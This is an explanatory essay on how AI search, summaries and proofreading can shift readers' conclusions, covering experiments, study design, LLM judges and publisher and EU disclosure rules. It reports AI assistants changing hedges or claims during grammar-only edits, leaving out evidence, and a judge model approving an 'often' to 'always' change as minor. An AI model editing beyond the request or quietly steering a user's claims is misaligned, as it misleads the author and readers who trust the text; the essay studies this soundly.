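Many products carry a notice that says only that an AI wrote the text, and there is little sign that this protects anyone. Schroeder and colleagues told some of their crowdworkers that the suggested labels came from AI, and those workers adopted them about as readily as workers who weren't told. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, knowing that the answers came from an AI may even have increased their influence. Participants still picked up the bias when the AI's answers were presented as another person's, but less of it.

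*When AI Disclosure Backfires* (Choi, Ghose and colleagues) tested an "AI-Generated" label on summaries of customer reviews, in a field experiment with 152,634 users of a website that sells cars. When the summary listed a car's strengths and weaknesses, adding the label raised the rate of appointments with dealers from 2.5% to 3.0% but lowered the rate of purchases from 0.10% to 0.05%. The size of that drop is uncertain because there were few purchases, 70 without the label and 38 with it. When the summary listed only strengths, the label slightly reduced appointments and made no difference to purchases.

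The researchers think the label, though meant as a caution, made the summary more believable because shoppers assumed an AI had systematically read all the reviews. That included the part about high maintenance costs, which they think put off shoppers who were about to spend around $62,000. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

### Why a warning can miss a suggestion or an omission

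Warnings about biased co-writing assistants did not reduce the shift in people's opinions, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warnings did. Orchinik and Rand based theirs on the theory that people resist persuasion more when they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. This may partly explain the difference, because people in a conversation with a chatbot know which claims are the chatbot's and can look for counterarguments. Orchinik and Rand's participants had also just stated their own opinion, so they had a position to defend.

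A suggested phrase is harder to resist because a writer who has built on it may regard the argument as her own. A warning about the assistant then no longer clearly applies to that argument.

When a summary leaves something out, the reader has no claim to dispute. The warning could lead the analyst to trust the summary of the fourteen-school study less, but it wouldn't tell her that the schools were in poor districts. The search alerts worked despite a similar problem, probably because the neglected pages were one click away.

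This explanation fits the results, but nobody seems to have tested it by giving the same warning to people facing an argument, a suggestion and an omission. The experiments also differed in topic, model and wording.

### What the defences could catch in the memo

Expertise, thinking first and warnings would not reliably reveal a ninth study that the assistant left out. Expertise is the most likely to help, because a specialist in school research might remember the study from a conference. Thinking first can help everyone else a little. If, before searching, the analyst writes down what evidence would count against a ban, she may notice that none of the eight studies looked for it. A warning could at most persuade her to run a second search.

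She has a better chance with the summaries. Someone who knows how to read studies would be suspicious of "Phone bans raise test scores", since a single study rarely justifies a claim that broad. But like the clinicians who read spun abstracts, she could doubt the evidence and still come away with a higher opinion of bans. She has to open the paper to find out that the gains were limited to the weakest pupils. A warning might help more than Orchinik and Rand's general one if it named the usual errors and told her to check who took part and how sure the researchers were.

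Thinking first is most useful for proofreading, because the analyst's draft records what she thought before the assistant changed anything. If she can see both versions, she doesn't need to know much about phone bans to notice that "might help some pupils" has become "will help pupils". When Schroeder and colleagues highlighted the model's labels in advance, so that workers only had to leave them alone, all five workers agreed on 38% of the model's labels, compared with 8% when they worked unaided. A clean corrected copy makes it just as easy to accept the assistant's changes, while tracked changes at least show her where to look. If she has overwritten the draft, she can only compare the new sentence with her memory of what she meant, and many people in the Swedish park study defended the opposite of an answer they had given minutes earlier.

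## How could the influence be measured?

No published experiment seems to have followed people who use AI only for summaries and proofreading through to their final conclusions. Such an experiment is feasible, and most of its parts already exist in other studies. The main difficulties are finding enough people and topics to detect a small effect, and deciding which changes of mind count as a problem.

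### The quantity to estimate

Suppose researchers score the analyst's conclusion from 0 (firmly against a county-wide phone ban) to 100 (firmly in favour). Let Y₁ be her score with the assistant and Y₀ the score she would have reached without it.

influence = Y₁ − Y₀

She writes only one memo, so nobody can observe both numbers. Random assignment can only give researchers the average influence across many people.

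The estimate also depends on what she would have done instead, and on whether researchers score her private view or her memo.

### Nine versions of the same task

An experiment could give a large number of policy staff the same question and the same eight studies. A random third would read the original papers, a third would read summaries written by a person, and a third would read summaries from a current AI assistant given only a plain request. Comparing the AI-summary group with the group that read the papers would show the effect of relying on the assistant instead of the sources. Comparing it with the human-summary group would show how much of that effect is due to AI rather than to condensing eight papers into a few pages. Because the list of studies is fixed, the effect of AI search would need a separate experiment.

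Everyone should have the same amount of time. People given the original papers may not finish reading them, but most analysts with a deadline wouldn't either.

After the writers finish their memos, the researchers randomly assign them again, this time to no edit, a human proofread or an AI proofread. The human and AI proofreaders get the same instruction to correct only grammar, spelling and punctuation. The writers then review the tracked changes and approve a final version. Those with no edit should also reread their memos before submitting them, so that the researchers don't mistake the effect of a second look for the effect of proofreading. If the researchers keep every version, they can distinguish the changes the assistant made from the ones the writer accepted.

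The two draws produce nine combinations, but the experiment doesn't need nine full-sized groups, because everyone who read AI summaries counts towards the reading comparison, whichever edit they got. Testing whether slanted summaries and altered hedges make each other's effects worse would take several times as many people.

### Three things to record

The first thing to measure is the position the finished memo takes. Röttger and colleagues had about ten readers rate each paragraph without any hint that AI might be involved, and their method can serve as a template. Raters could score how strongly each memo favours a ban and how certain it sounds. They might still recognise an AI's style, so the researchers should ask them at the end to guess which memos had AI help.

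The second thing to measure is the writer's private view, ideally both before and after the task. The earlier measurement removes much of the noise from people's different starting opinions. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of attitudes to automated nuclear weapons, cites research by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston in which repeated measurement cut standard errors by 20% to 58%. The number of people needed depends on the square of the standard error, so a study that needed 800 people per group would need only about 140 to 510.

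Asking participants for their views before they use the assistant may commit them to those views and so reduce its influence. The researchers could ask weeks earlier, as in the second co-writing experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. They could also ask only a random half of the participants beforehand and check whether being asked made a difference.

The third thing to measure is how much influence people think the summaries had. A study could ask them, on the same scale as the conclusion, "Where do you think you would have ended up if you had read the original papers?" The helpfulness ranking that Wang and colleagues used is too indirect for this. Suppose readers of the AI summaries say, on average, that the summaries moved them 1 point towards a ban, and the random comparison shows that they moved 6. Then about 5 points of the average shift went unrecognised. This question has to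 come last, since it could make people reconsider their other answers.

Even this design can't identify which individuals were influenced without knowing it, since some of those who deny any influence will be right.

### How many people?

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level. For a comparison of two averages, *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the number of people needed in each group as

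n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and d is the expected effect in standard deviations. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, rounds 15.7 up to 16, which makes the calculation easy to do by hand.

| Expected effect | People per group | Where an effect of this size comes from |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.25 | about 250 | One-sided health summaries, on attitudes |
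| d = 0.14 | about 800 | Default history summaries against Wikipedia |
| d = 0.07 | about 3,200 | Half the history effect |

Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of participants needed to detect it. With three reading groups, detecting an effect like the one in the history experiment would therefore take about 2,400 participants. Each would have to read several studies and write a memo, which is far more expensive than a five-minute survey.

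The same formula shows why the history result needs repeating. If its four groups were equal in size, each had about 478 people, and the study had slightly less than a 60% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.14. Studies with low power also tend to overestimate the effects they detect, so it would be wise to plan for a smaller effect. A strict proofread probably affects writers' beliefs even less. Xu and colleagues had about 400 people in each of five groups, which was enough for the deliberately slanted summaries they tested but would be too few for most ordinary ones.

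### When the average hides the effect

Even a large study can miss an influence if it measures only averages. If one author is at +1 (for a ban) and another at −1 (against it), and an assistant softens both memos to half their strength, the average stays at 0 although both memos have changed.

| | Supporter | Opponent | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
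| After editing | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The assistant changed both memos and halved the spread, but the average is 0 both times, so a test of averages would find nothing. Something like this happened in the printed grammar edits of the student essays, where the model made both the enthusiast's and the sceptic's essays on self-driving cars more cautious.

Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance made writers seem more confident on average and reduced the standard deviation of perceived confidence from 24.1 to 20.5 points. Writers whose own paragraphs seemed unconfident (at the 10th percentile) gained 18.3 points, while those at the 90th percentile gained only 2.6. Chance could explain some of that difference, because a paragraph that gets an unusually low rating partly by chance will tend to score higher the next time even if it isn't changed. The narrower spread is better evidence,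 since this kind of chance affects ratings both with and without AI.

A study can avoid this problem by reporting the spread as well as the average, and by scoring each memo's movement relative to its author's starting point. In the example, both authors moved half a point away from their original side, so each scores −0.5 and the two shifts don't cancel out. Researchers still need the unedited group as a baseline, because some scores would have moved towards the middle anyway.

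### Why more people can't replace more topics

If all the memos were about phone bans, the study would measure AI's effect only on memos about phone bans. Such a result can badly mislead anyone who wants a general answer. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of studies, but *The Limits (and Strengths) of Single-Topic Experiments* (Clifford and Rainey, 2025) found that with 1,000 people and one randomly chosen topic, the interval contained the typical effect across topics only 72% of the time.

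Adding people makes this worse. With 3,000 people, the figure drops to 51%, because the estimate gets more precise about one topic that may be unusual. If researchers choose a topic on which they expect a large effect, the interval from a study of 1,000 people misses the typical effect about a third of the time, and when it misses, it is nearly always too high.

These figures depend on how much effects vary between topics. Clifford and Rainey took theirs from an experiment on party cues, which tell people where a political party stands on a policy. On a seven-point scale, individual answers had a standard deviation of 1.87, and the effect of the cue varied across policies with a standard deviation of 0.18. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI summaries. If N people are spread evenly over K randomly chosen topics, the standard error of the typical effect is

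√(4 × 1.87² / N + 0.18² / K)

This is 0.18 with a million people and one topic, but about 0.125 with 1,000 people and 20 topics. The smaller study gives the better general answer because adding people does not shrink the second term.

The practical method is topic sampling, in which researchers draw topics at random from a defined list, run the same experiment on each, and pool the results in a statistical model that also estimates how much the effect differs between topics. Clifford, Leeper and Rainey (2024), in *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling*, did this for party cues and found that the effect varied considerably from policy to policy in a partly predictable way. For the memo experiment, the list might be questions that county departments have faced in recent years.

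Some studies cover many topics. Röttger and colleagues used 100 political propositions, but the history experiment used only two events, and all the student essays were about self-driving cars. Testing a single summary is also too narrow, because a model may write a different one each time, so researchers need several summaries for each study.

### Can software check the text?

A study with thousands of memos would produce thousands of summaries and edits, too many for people to compare line by line. A language model could do a first pass, perhaps with the paired certainty test that Belem and colleagues developed. But a model that checks for changed meaning can miss the changes that matter here.

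In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted one known error in each of 80 passages. One passage described a mineral sample with "roughly" 1.5 percent water by weight, and Kaliutau changed "roughly" to "exactly". If the true figure is 1.49 percent, the original sentence is right and the altered one is wrong. Other edits changed how likely something was, or how often it happened.

Four models then judged whether the altered passage kept the meaning of the original. In one version, the planted change was the only difference. In another, a model had also reworded the surrounding text but left the altered sentence as it was. In a third, the judges saw the same reworded text with a short checklist of changes to look for, in qualifications, frequency, scope, cause and certainty, and instructions to reject a text with any such change even if the gist matched. The table shows how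 often each judge wrongly approved the passage.

| Judge | Planted change only | Surrounding text reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |

Among passages with a usable verdict in both versions, rewording raised false approval by 23 to 60 percentage points, and the checklist cut it by 24 to 76 points. The judges sometimes noticed the change. DeepSeek approved a reworded passage that changed "often" to "always", and described the shift as "minor" in its explanation. With the checklist, it rejected the same passage.

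The checklist may look better here than it would in practice. One model did all the rewording, and a review of 24 reworded passages found possible changes beyond the planted ones in 20 of them. A judge with the checklist could therefore have rejected a passage for one of those other changes and still got credit for a correct answer. The test also included no thorough but faithful paraphrases, so it can't show how many good edits the checklist would reject. A single annotator chose the planted changes, and in at least one case the reworded text later mentioned an exception to "always", which made approving the passage easier to defend.

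Using a second AI model to check the first one's judgments helps, but it can't reveal errors that both models miss. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, Yang and Wang (2026) had GPT-6.1-Sol check edits to machine-learning papers and Claude Opus 5.5 recheck a sample. The two models agreed on 86.6% of 1,323 items. One of the researchers then examined 30 edits that the first model had accepted and the second had rejected, and judged 13 of them invalid.

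Yang and Wang's results also suggest checking small pieces. None of their 28 rewrites of whole papers passed the checks, and the failures included altered hedges and plans described as finished work. About 70% of their single-paragraph edits passed, and the human check found no fault in the 20 approved presentation edits it covered. Kaliutau's judges also did better when little else had changed. For the memo experiment, a judge could use the checklist to compare each sentence with its original. People could check a random sample of both the approved and the rejected edits to estimate the judge's error rate.

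### Which influence is legitimate?

If the AI summaries shift people's conclusions, some of the shift may come from people learning something from them, so researchers need a way to tell helpful influence from harmful influence.

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose judging AI influence against deliberative polls. In these polls, a representative sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses a policy in small groups and questions competing experts. The organisers measure participants' opinions before and after. This standard is appealing because people who disagree about a policy might still agree that the process is a fair way to change someone's mind.

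The researchers had 4,088 Americans chat with one of six models. Most discussed a policy topic, while a control group talked about travel. Across 65 proposals, the average shifts in opinion after the policy chats correlated with the shifts in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. The control group showed no such correlation, which suggests that discussing the policy mattered, not just contact with a chatbot. About 44% of those who discussed a policy said the chat had changed their views, so much of this influence was not hidden.

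The effects of the AI chats only partly resembled those of deliberation. Deliberation had brought people's opinions closer together, reducing the standard deviation by 0.13 on a 0-to-10 scale. After the AI chats, opinions were about 0.1 further apart, although the difference from the control group was not statistically significant. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans also narrowed by 0.31 in the polls but did not narrow after the chats. One possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that people hear what they want to hear more often from models than from strangers with opposing views.

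A correlation with deliberative polls doesn't by itself show that a model helps people reason. If citizens who deliberate tend to move in one political direction, a model that favours that direction would also do well on the test. Hewitt and colleagues point out that similar shifts can come from different mechanisms, and that an AI might sometimes inform people better than a poll would. They don't want developers to train models to match the polls. The polls also go out of date, and the organisers have to decide what counts as balanced briefing material.

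For summaries, the memo experiment could set a more direct standard by adding a small group who read all eight papers in full, with several days and a statistician's help. The influence looks helpful if the AI summaries move hurried readers towards that group's conclusions, and harmful if they move them away, whatever the political direction. The careful readers could still be wrong, but their errors wouldn't come from a summary that left out the poor districts.

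### Switching a feature on and off

Researchers can randomly switch an AI feature on for some users and off for others to see what happens over months of ordinary work, which a laboratory study can't show.

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on *The Washington Post*'s website in late 2024. Of 37,561 readers who searched the site, 10,922 saw an AI answer above the usual results. When the researchers counted both the answers and the articles opened, these readers covered a wider range of topics, equivalent to 5.6 equally common topics each instead of 4.6. This goes against the fear that AI search narrows what people read, but the count included the topics of every article an answer cited, up to five per answer, whether or not the reader opened it. When the researchers counted only the articles people opened, they found no significant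 difference in how concentrated each person's reading was.

The study measured exposure rather than conclusions. It inferred what the answers covered from the articles they cited, so it can't show which claims or qualifications the answers left out.

Researchers can also run such a test without the company's help. In Agarwal and Sen's *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for up to two weeks. For a random group, the extension hid the AI summaries at the top of Google's results and moved the other results up to fill the gap. On searches that would normally produce a summary, people who saw it clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't. Participants generally did not recognise what the extension had changed, and hiding the summaries did not affect their satisfaction with their searches.

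Neither study measured what people believed about the subjects they searched for, but a survey before and after the search would be simple to add. Researchers could also extend the studies by replacing a summary with a version that restores the missing hedges, which would test the effect of the hedges directly.

In a field experiment, if only half of the people with a feature use it for the survey's topic, an effect of 0.14 shrinks to 0.07 across the whole group, and the study needs about 3,200 people per group instead of 800. People also resist changes they dislike. When Agarwal and Sen's extension sent every search in a third group to Google's conversational AI Mode, many participants dropped out or tried to get round it, so the remaining users were no longer a random sample. In an office, colleagues would pass summaries to each other, so randomising whole teams would be better.

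Switching the feature on and off for the same person in alternate weeks works well for studying edits, because each document is new. It works less well for studying opinions, because a view that changed in the first week may not change back in the second.

### A test for one author

The analyst can't run an experiment on herself, but she can make the assistant's influence easier to see.

Before she searches, she should write down her view of phone bans, how confident she is from 0 to 100, and what finding would change her mind. She should save this note where the assistant can't edit it and leave it out of her request for sources. If her conclusion has changed by the end of the week, she can't tell from the note whether the assistant changed it, because she has also learned about the subject. But she should be able to name the studies that changed her mind, and she should read those in full.

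Next, she can take one important study and get two summaries of it, from different assistants or in separate conversations. She should compare both with the paper, checking who took part, what the main result was, and how sure the researchers were. Differences between the summaries show her which passages to look up, but she still needs to read the paper, because models tend to make the same kinds of error and both summaries may be wrong where they agree. She should also do this for a second study chosen at random, since she may have judged the first one most important because its summary sounded most impressive.

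Finally, she should ask for the proofread as tracked changes and check every edit to a word such as "may", "suggests", "some", "often", "roughly" or "not". A quick test, drawn from Kaliutau's example, is to look for a situation that the old sentence allows and the new one rules out. For example, "a ban might help some pupils" allows for a ban that helps nobody, but "a ban will help pupils" doesn't. If she finds such a situation, the edit has changed her claim, and she should restore the original unless she has evidence for the new version.

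She can also count how many changes make the wording more confident and how many make it more cautious. If the assistant altered eight hedges and was equally likely to move each one in either direction, all eight would move the same way only about once in 128 memos. Such a run would suggest a consistent tendency, though in a very cautious draft most changes can only make the wording more confident. It would also be a good reason to check the summaries again for the same tendency.

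## How do disclosure rules and AI developers treat these uses?

Journals disagree about whether authors must declare AI proofreading or AI literature searches. EU law requires companies to mark AI summaries but not light edits. Anthropic and OpenAI have published standards under which their models should correct a user's grammar without changing the user's claims, but nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether the models do so.

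Most of the disclosure rules depend on the task the author gave the assistant. That makes them easy to apply, but an author who asked for a grammar check may not know that the assistant did something else.

### Copy-editing in journals

Springer Nature used to let authors leave AI copy-editing undeclared, provided that a person was accountable for the final text and the authors agreed that the edits reflected their original work. Its page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* defined "AI assisted copy editing" as AI-made "improvements to human-generated texts for readability and style" and corrections to grammar, spelling, punctuation and tone. The definition covered changes to wording and formatting, but not "generative editorial work" or content that the tool created by itself.

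This definition is broad enough that an author could reasonably have treated a change from "might" to "will" as exempt, since hedges are a matter of wording and arguably of tone. Under the condition about original work, that change would not be exempt, but an author could apply the condition only after noticing the change.

Springer Nature has since dropped the exemption. Its current *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* says that authors should declare AI-assisted copy editing. The August version of *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) also sorts AI uses by risk. Polishing the language is green, or low risk. "Extensive copy editing" is amber, a category for uses that may influence "interpretation, framing, emphasis, or evaluative judgement". The publisher doesn't say when copy editing becomes extensive. It expects green uses to be reversible and verifiable, which favours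 tracked changes over a clean corrected copy.

Under Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals*, updated in June 2026, authors still need not declare basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation, but they should declare substantive changes to sentence structure or to the organisation of a passage. Changing "might" to "will" alters neither the structure nor the organisation. Zhang (2026) explains the update for Elsevier's authors in *Updated generative AI policies for journals* and adds substantive changes to content, which could cover an altered hedge. Someone who read only the policy's main disclosure rule would miss that addition. Elsevier also exempts the spelling and grammar checkers in word processors because they aren't generative AI, but that reason doesn't hold if the checker runs on a language model.

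*Science* and its sister journals have moved in the opposite direction from Springer Nature. In January 2023, editor-in-chief Holden Thorp wrote that authors could not use text generated by ChatGPT or any other AI tool. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023) reports that the journals reversed the ban that November. According to *Science (AAAS) AI Policy*, a guide from Manusights, which sells manuscript checks, authors now need not declare using AI for corrections or edits that make the language clearer, but they must still declare using it for drafting or translation.

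Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which added a section on AI in January 2026. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* tells authors, reviewers and editors to disclose which AI tool they used at any stage, including editing, and for what purpose. It gives no exemption for copy-editing but leaves each journal to write its own policy. The JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, updated its rules in August 2026 and does not require authors to disclose standard grammar and spelling checks, according to Editage, which sells editing services.

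Other journals exempt no AI use from disclosure. *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors* (Reiter and Berinsky, 2026), written by the journal's editors, requires authors in the *American Journal of Political Science* to disclose any AI tool they used to prepare the manuscript or do the research. The publisher John Benjamins includes editing among the uses that authors should declare. Its *AI policy* warns that generative AI may change a text's meaning and "voice", and that the publisher may reject work whose authors fail to declare such use.

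AI conferences also have different rules. NeurIPS told authors in 2025 that they need not declare a language model used only for writing, editing or formatting, while ICLR required authors to disclose any use of one for its 2026 meeting, including proofreading.

### Searches and summaries

The rules on searching may matter more to the analyst's conclusion than those on grammar, since a search can leave out a whole study. The JAMA Network requires authors to disclose AI literature searches in the acknowledgements, according to RheumNow, a rheumatology news site. In its *AI Best Practices*, however, the American Academy of Family Physicians exempts the AI overviews that search engines generate.

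| Publisher or group | AI finds sources | AI summarises sources |
|---|---|---|
| Springer Nature | Declare, and verify the results | Declare, and verify the results |
| Elsevier | Declare if the tool selects, collates, generates or edits references | Allowed, under the general duty to declare AI help with a manuscript |
| *Science* journals | No declaration | Not among the uses that Manusights lists |
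| JAMA Network | Declare in the acknowledgements | No separate rule in RheumNow's account |
| AAFP | Declare, apart from search engines' AI overviews | Declare, apart from search engines' AI overviews |

The AAFP exemption covers the format that Xu and colleagues imitated in their experiment with one-sided summaries. An author whose view shifted after reading such an overview would have nothing to declare. But authors don't normally declare newspaper articles they read or conversations with colleagues either, and these can also change their minds.

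Systematic reviews are traditionally stricter about disclosure, and Tay, of the Singapore Management University library, notes that their authors routinely disclose every search tool they used. The search is part of a review's method, and readers can't judge whether the evidence is complete without knowing how the authors found it. The analyst's memo draws its conclusion from eight studies, so it resembles a review more than a report of a new experiment. She has good reason to record her search even if her employer has no rule about it.

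Elsevier requires disclosure and also makes authors responsible for checking the "accuracy, comprehensiveness, and impartiality" of AI output. The analyst would need to do a second search to check comprehensiveness, and a disclosure that names the tool doesn't show that anyone did one.

### The EU's exception for standard editing

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it. Systems are exempt if they perform "an assistive function for standard editing" or do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. According to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, suppliers had to comply from 2 August 2026 for systems launched on or after that date and by 2 December 2026 for older ones, so the duty now covers both.

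In its July guidelines on the exceptions, the European Commission (2026) defines standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating new content, for example by making small changes to grammar and readability. An edit goes beyond this if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". Grammar correction, spellchecking and minor polishing are exempt. Summaries need a mark, as do paraphrases that change the style, structure and meaning of a text.

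The Commission's earlier draft treated AI translations as substantive changes that needed a mark, according to the law firm Covington, but the final guidelines exempt them. The Commission is concerned with whether the meaning is preserved rather than how much of the text is new, so translation falls in the same category as correcting a comma, even though the model chooses every word of the output.

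The marking duty doesn't cover systems that only select or rank existing content, because they create nothing new. If the analyst worked in an EU country, the provider of her assistant would have to mark its summary of the fourteen-school study but not its choice of eight studies.

The same chatbot can search, summarise and proofread. The Commission says that the marking duty does not apply to text the system has altered only in a minor way, even if the system can also generate content. Providers therefore have to classify individual outputs. The Commission's definition of standard editing depends on the result, so providers can't exempt every request to "fix the grammar", though that would be easiest. The sentence "The evidence shows that a ban will help pupils" came from a grammar request, but it doesn't count as standard editing because it no longer means what the analyst wrote.

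It is less clear whether one changed hedge in a long memo counts as a substantial alteration. The Commission requires a significant manipulation, judged case by case. To apply the test strictly, a provider would need software that detects small changes in certainty, which Kaliutau's judges often missed in reworded text.

Even a correctly applied mark would show the county councillors only that an AI system had generated or altered text, not which claim had changed. Article 50(4) of the Act separately covers people and organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest. They must say that AI generated or altered the text, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A published memo on phone bans could qualify for that exemption even if the reviewer had missed the altered sentence.

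### The case for exempting light edits

The most practical argument is the burden on authors and editors. AI editing is so common among researchers that if everyone declared it, editors would probably stop reading the declarations. Zhang writes that readers should be able to see where AI played "a meaningful role", and hundreds of notes about corrected commas would make those cases harder to find.

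Another reason is fairness to people writing in a second language. They tend to need more correction than native speakers, so a strict rule makes them declare AI use more often, and an editor might think less of a paper with such a declaration. Elsevier seems to apply similar reasoning when it exempts authors from disclosing disability-related assistive technology that they use solely for accessibility.

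Publishers also stress that authors are responsible for every sentence, no matter who or what suggested it. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) reports that the JAMA Network reminded authors of this again in its August update. This rule settles who is to blame for "will help pupils", but it doesn't help anyone find the error. If the analyst overlooked the change, she would accept responsibility for the memo in good faith and it would still be wrong.

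### The case against

An exemption for harmless edits works only if authors can tell which edits were harmless. Grammar edits sometimes change claims, and a writer who missed the change would honestly report that the assistant had only corrected her language. John Benjamins' warning about changes in meaning is a reason to require a declaration for every AI edit, so that an editor knows to ask what the tool did.

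The usual declaration is too vague to show whether an AI tool changed a paper's meaning. Elsevier's template has authors name the tool and their reason for using it, then state that they reviewed the output and take full responsibility. An author could write the same statement whether the proofread was perfect or reversed a comparison. There is also little evidence that labeling AI text protects readers, so a stricter rule might add paperwork without making anyone more careful.

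Elsevier's advice on record-keeping looks more useful. It suggests that authors keep their prompts, the tool's output and evidence of their own review, such as tracked changes, and expects them to provide documentation if an editor asks. With a saved draft, an editor could find the altered hedge in seconds. A journal could exempt proofreading from declaration but still require authors to keep the version they wrote, which would spare second-language writers the public label and give editors something to check. STM (2025), an association of academic publishers, takes a softer approach, recommending that publishers decide activity by activity what authors must declare and encourage them to declare AI use in ambiguous cases.

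Any rule also depends on authors following it. Nair, writing for the editing company Enago, reports that in cancer-research journals, AI text was flagged in 36% of abstracts but only 9% of authors disclosed using AI. Some of that gap could come from detection errors, or from authors who thought their use was too minor to mention. Still, its size suggests that editors can't treat a missing declaration as evidence that nobody used AI. Abulibdeh, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *From policing authors to stewarding science*, argue that journals have concentrated on authorship and disclosure and left gaps in enforcement and other areas.

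### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document on how their models should behave that is relevant to proofreading. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic rules out creating false impressions through selective framing as well as false statements. It wants Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive political topics. It treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation. Anthropic also wants Claude to stay within the scope of a request, and to point out apparent mistakes but leave the decision to the user.

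OpenAI is more specific about text. The 2025 editions of its Model Spec say that a model asked to transform a text, for instance by translating or reformatting it, should not change anything the user didn't ask it to change. They also forbid the model to steer users towards its own agenda, including by using selective emphasis or leaving out viewpoints.

Together, these standards suggest what an assistant should do when it proofreads a claim it doubts. Suppose the analyst's draft says "All eight studies finds higher test scores", and the assistant can see from the same conversation that two of them found no change. The assistant has three options.

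- It could correct the grammar and silently change "all eight" to "six of the eight". The memo would be more accurate, but the assistant would have altered a claim without permission, and she might never notice.
- It could correct the grammar and say nothing. Her claim would be intact, but she would sign an error that the assistant had spotted.
- It could correct "finds" to "find", leave "all eight" in place, and tell her in a separate note that two studies found no change.

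The note fits both companies' standards best because it keeps the doubt out of her text and lets her decide what to do about it. A good human proofreader does the same by writing a query in the margin.

Whether the assistant should speak up is less obvious when the claim isn't a plain error. If the analyst writes that a ban is worth the disruption, she is making a judgement that reasonable people dispute, and an assistant asked only for grammar has little reason to comment. If she writes that bans raise test scores, the assistant may know of evidence on both sides. A short query could help her, but an assistant that queried every debatable sentence would be offering opinions she had decided not to ask for. The general principles leave the assistant a lot of room to judge when a doubt is strong enough to mention.

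### Do the models comply?

Published standards describe how a company wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they do behave. In the closest published evidence on editing, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini added objections to the enthusiast's essay on self-driving cars during a grammar edit. That would break OpenAI's rule on transforming text if the model had received only a request to fix the grammar. But it had presumably also received an expert's comments, so the example doesn't show whether the model broke the rule.

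Both companies published tests of political even-handedness in late 2025. Anthropic's test compared a model's responses to paired requests from opposing political sides. The two companies' tests covered answers and other generated text, not corrections to a user's draft, but the paired design would work well for proofreading. Researchers could write drafts for and against phone bans with identical grammatical mistakes and equally doubtful claims, ask a model to check the grammar, and count the unmentioned changes and the queries on each side.

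How often an assistant queries a draft would matter even if it never altered a claim. It could question weak evidence in drafts that favour a ban and pass over equally weak evidence in drafts that oppose one. Every query would be visible and might be fair, but no writer would see how the assistant had treated the other side's drafts.
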